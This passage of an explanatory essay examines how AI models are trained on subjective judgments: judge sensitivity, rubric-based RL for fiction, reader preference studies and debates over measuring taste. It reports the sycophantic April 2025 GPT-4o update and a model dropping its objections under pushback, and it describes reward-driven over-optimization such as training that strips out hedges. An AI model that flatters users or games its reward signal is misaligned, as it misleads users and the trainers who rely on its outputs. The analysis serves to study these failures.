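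At those settings, the judges ignored 94.5% of the harmless edits on average but responded to only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout worst, at 9.3%. The judges caught 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim, 26.2% of those that made it more forceful, and 21.0% of those that deleted a hedge.

A judge that gives the same verdict with and without "may" doesn't reward the policy for keeping the word. If another part of the reward favours a confident tone, as many scorers do, training will tend to remove "may".

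All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. The 94.5% also doesn't cover padding. The researchers had planned two kinds of edit that added words, but dropped both because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim. A test of whether judges respond to a colder letter would face a similar problem, because readers would first have to agree that an edit had made the letter colder, and the copy-editors in the slop study hardly agreed on tone.

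### Stories that people also preferred

Trainers can test a judge before training by editing responses and checking whether its scores change as they should. After training, someone has to read what the policy writes to find out whether the scores still track what trainers want.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to write short fiction using one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on the criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model over-optimizes the previous one.

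The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B. For each criterion, it compares every pair among eight drafts, and a draft's score is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{newest}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}(w_{\text{earlier}})$$

Here *w* is the share of wins. A draft that wins six of seven comparisons on the newest criterion and averages three of seven on the earlier ones gets 0.64. The method requires many comparisons. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria take 364 for every prompt.

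Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 had chosen the trained model's story at a similar rate, 73.9%, on a separate set of prompts.

The annotators were unanimous on 70.8% of the comparisons. If they had chosen independently, each favouring the trained model at the average rate, they would have been unanimous on about 38%. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.53, far higher than the copy-editors' kappa on slop. Their task was probably easier, since a thousand steps of training can make two stories very different.

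This is much better evidence than Meta's 38 comparisons. The outcome also differs from that in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where the medical policies' answers usually lost to the original model's when judges didn't see the rubric. The pairwise comparisons seem to explain most of the gain in fiction. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, using them without gradually introducing criteria gave a win rate of 69.6%, while introducing criteria gradually but scoring each draft on its own gave 55.7%.

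The human check covers only the comparison with an untrained 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 also preferred the new method to ordinary rubric training 71.4% of the time, but the paper describes no human comparison of the two methods. The model judges also disagreed on some results. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave it an average rubric score of 40.0, slightly below the original model's 40.8.

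### The flattering update to GPT-4o

That study used annotators in place of actual readers. In April 2025, OpenAI added ratings from actual users to its reward signal, and the resulting model was worse.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

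OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

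Suppose, for example, that a user plans to leave a steady job to sell candles. A frank reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 10% of the reward, the frank reply wins by 0.68 to 0.63. At 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.64. The change in weight alone makes training push the policy toward the flattering reply. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

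Its tests before release mostly gave good results. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But one of the A/B test's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure, so the measure couldn't have revealed the problem.

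Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company chose the users' positive response over the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

More representative graders would not have prevented this, because the graders were ChatGPT's own users. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction. Someone can enjoy being told that their plan for a candle business is brilliant, then wish six months later that the reply had mentioned the cost of rent.

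OpenAI promised to let personality and reliability problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. The earlier post adds plans to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to offer several default personalities, because a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Both posts appeared within days of the incident, too early to show whether the plans work. The diagnosis is also preliminary, since OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the feedback signal.

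### Trained writers and general readers

Readers of the same prose can also want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. The 28 writers, who did not judge their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

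In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| AI passage | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| From a prompted model | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| From a prompted model | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| From a fine-tuned model | Better written | 58% | 70% |
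| From a fine-tuned model | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for the fine-tuned models are the paper's own estimates, and those for the prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios. These ratios make the preferences look larger than they were because the paper divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. A 58% preference, or odds of about 1.4 to 1, appears as 1.87. The trained writers' "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing corresponds to ordinary odds of between 2.5 and 2.8 to 1.

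The difference between the groups is still large. A reward model fitted to the general readers' votes would have scored prompted AI prose slightly higher than writing that the trained writers preferred almost three times in four. If a developer had weighted every vote equally, the 516 general readers would have outvoted the 28 trained writers.

The general readers agreed on which passage was better only slightly more often than chance, though. Their kappa for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, so their 57% reflects a weak average tendency rather than a shared taste.

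After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues link this to the disappearance of habits such as clichés. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning taught GPT-4o to reproduce each author's passages from summaries of their content, and no grader or judge model scored its output during training. Good examples may work better than a reward for teaching a model to imitate a particular author.

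The contest wasn't quite even. The fine-tuned models learned from an author's complete works, while the writers' instructions included 20 excerpts. The writers were also imitating someone else's voice for $75 a passage, so the result doesn't show how well they would have written in their own. Each fine-tuned model supplied just one passage, for a total of 30 AI texts.

The study's results don't determine which group a developer should follow. Trained writers are the better guide for a literary magazine, while a publisher of holiday thrillers may care more about general readers. For medical advice, patients can judge whether an explanation is clear, but a doctor has to check its accuracy. The best judge of a condolence letter is the widow who receives it, and a trained writer's opinion may not matter to her.

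### When an average suits nobody

Suppose half of all bereaved readers like a plain letter and half like an ornate one. A third letter is somewhere in between.

| Letter | Readers who like plain letters | Readers who like ornate letters | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| In between | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Ornate | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

A policy trained on average ratings learns to write the letter in between, although neither group likes it best. If everyone has to receive the same letter, this is defensible because nobody hates it. But a policy with information about the reader's group could score 9 every time.

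The compromise letter has the highest average only because both groups find it tolerable. If each group gave it a 5, its average would fall below those of the other two letters, and training could move the policy toward either extreme. Collecting comparisons instead of ratings would lose even more information. Each letter would win half its comparisons with each of the others, so a Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score.

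*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automated scores match human judgments when people disagree. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended requests from real users, and 25 human verdicts on each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the human averages with scores from six leading reward models and four judge models, including GPT-4o. The correlations were substantially lower for responses that people disagreed about most and for responses that people considered about equally good.

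Some of this fall is unavoidable. A scorer that is usually within one point of the human average can separate letters that average 2 from letters that average 4, but it can't order letters that all average about 3.5. Another panel of people would also find those letters harder to rank. Researchers could show how much of the fall comes from the scorers by checking how well 12 of the annotators predict the other 13 on the same responses.

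Jiang and colleagues point out that a reward model often gives clearly different scores to responses that people like equally. During training, GRPO then pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring ones and makes the others rarer for no good reason.

The same paper found that models already tend to give similar answers. The researchers sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then measured how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but some of that gap is expected because two answers to one request share a subject.

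The examples are more persuasive than the averages. When the 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 responses fell into two clusters, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases.

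The study doesn't establish why models converge, and shared training data could matter as much as rewards. But an ordinary reward can't discourage convergence, because it scores each response without comparing it to what other users received. "Time is a river" might deserve a high score the first time, and the judge will keep rewarding it, as happened with the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' study.

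Some training methods narrow a model's range of outputs less than others. Motwani and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Their method kept 93% of the starting model's entropy, while ordinary rubric training kept 73%. High entropy doesn't guarantee different ideas, because a model could still describe time as a river in a hundred different ways.

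### Arguments over whether taste can be trained

People in the field disagree about whether these problems are temporary. In the conference talk *Ending AI Slop*, Castello Branco (2026) argues that "capability follows measurability", so models will improve at design and writing once developers find better ways to measure parts of them. "Great design" is too vague to check, but a company's brand has particular colours, type and spacing. A developer can ask a model for a new page and check the page against those specifications without rewarding the model for copying the old one.

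For the parts that remain a matter of preference, Castello Branco wants each verdict stored with information about who gave it. If two designers disagree about whether a heading lines up with the text below, one may have made a mistake, and someone should check. If they disagree about style, both may be right, and averaging their verdicts would discard information the developer paid for. In the condolence example, the developer would keep both the 9 and the 2, record what kind of reader gave each, and train the policy to use that information.

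Castello Branco founded Taste Labs, which sells data and evaluation to AI developers and works with more than a thousand experts. The company gains if developers conclude that they need carefully collected expert judgements. The talk gives no measured comparison with cheaper data, and Castello Branco acknowledges that the company can't always find out how its data affected a client's model. The proposal also requires information about the reader at the time of writing, which a developer may not have. For example, the developer may not know what kind of prose a widow prefers when she asks a chatbot for help with a reply.

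Others think measurements will keep going out of date unless people correct them. In an essay presented as an early attempt, anruigu (2026), a researcher who previously worked at X and xAI, defines taste as "scalable subjective supervision". anruigu imagines one model making memes and another judging them, with both learning as they go. The judge comes to reward absurdity and random combinations of words because the generator can produce these reliably. Eventually the two models agree completely about memes that no person finds funny. anruigu proposes retraining periodically on fresh examples of what people find funny, and having the model refer cases to people when it is uncertain.

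This is a thought experiment, and the results from *Rubric Curriculum RL* count somewhat against it. That policy trained for more than a thousand steps with no new human feedback, and people still preferred its stories. But people had written the criteria, and the judge was frozen, so the policy and judge couldn't drift together. OpenAI had a continuous supply of human feedback for the GPT-4o update, but that feedback was part of the problem. Human supervision helps only if the people involved can notice what has gone wrong, as the expert testers partly could.

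A related argument in October 2026 concerned research taste, the judgement scientists use to choose and design experiments. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research that compares models with 24 human experts on eight tasks from AI development. Models' research taste, as measured by TasteVal, had reportedly doubled about every three months since December 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about one-thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the benchmark as one reason to expect self-improving AI in 2027 instead of 2028. Anthropic makes Claude, so he has a stake in the result.

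The disagreement is largely about how to define research taste. TasteVal tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets results, but not whether it can choose a problem worth working on, so a model could score perfectly and still pursue questions nobody needs answered. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, an early research update, focuses on selecting experiments. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote of such benchmarks in *AI #189* that AIs are good at "the type of research taste we can measure".

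The most sceptical position is that optimizing for approval destroys taste. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* argues that taste consists mainly of rejection, and that a person with good taste finds most things intolerable. It considers the obstacle commercial, not technical, because AI companies need products that please nearly everyone, and a model that rejects most of what its users like would not. As evidence, it describes an exchange in which Claude Fable 5.2 found five flaws in the essay, then withdrew every objection when the writer argued back.

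One such exchange proves little, since the objections may have been bad. But the argument fits what happened to GPT-4o, where rewarding the model for users' approval made it more approving of them. It fits less well with the author-specific models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. Each learned from one writer's books without having to please the general public, and trained writers preferred the results. The models cost a median of $81 per author to train and run, so a small publisher could afford one that suits only its own readers. The study showed that the models could write in a chosen style, but it didn't test whether they would turn down a bad manuscript and stick to the decision when its author complained.
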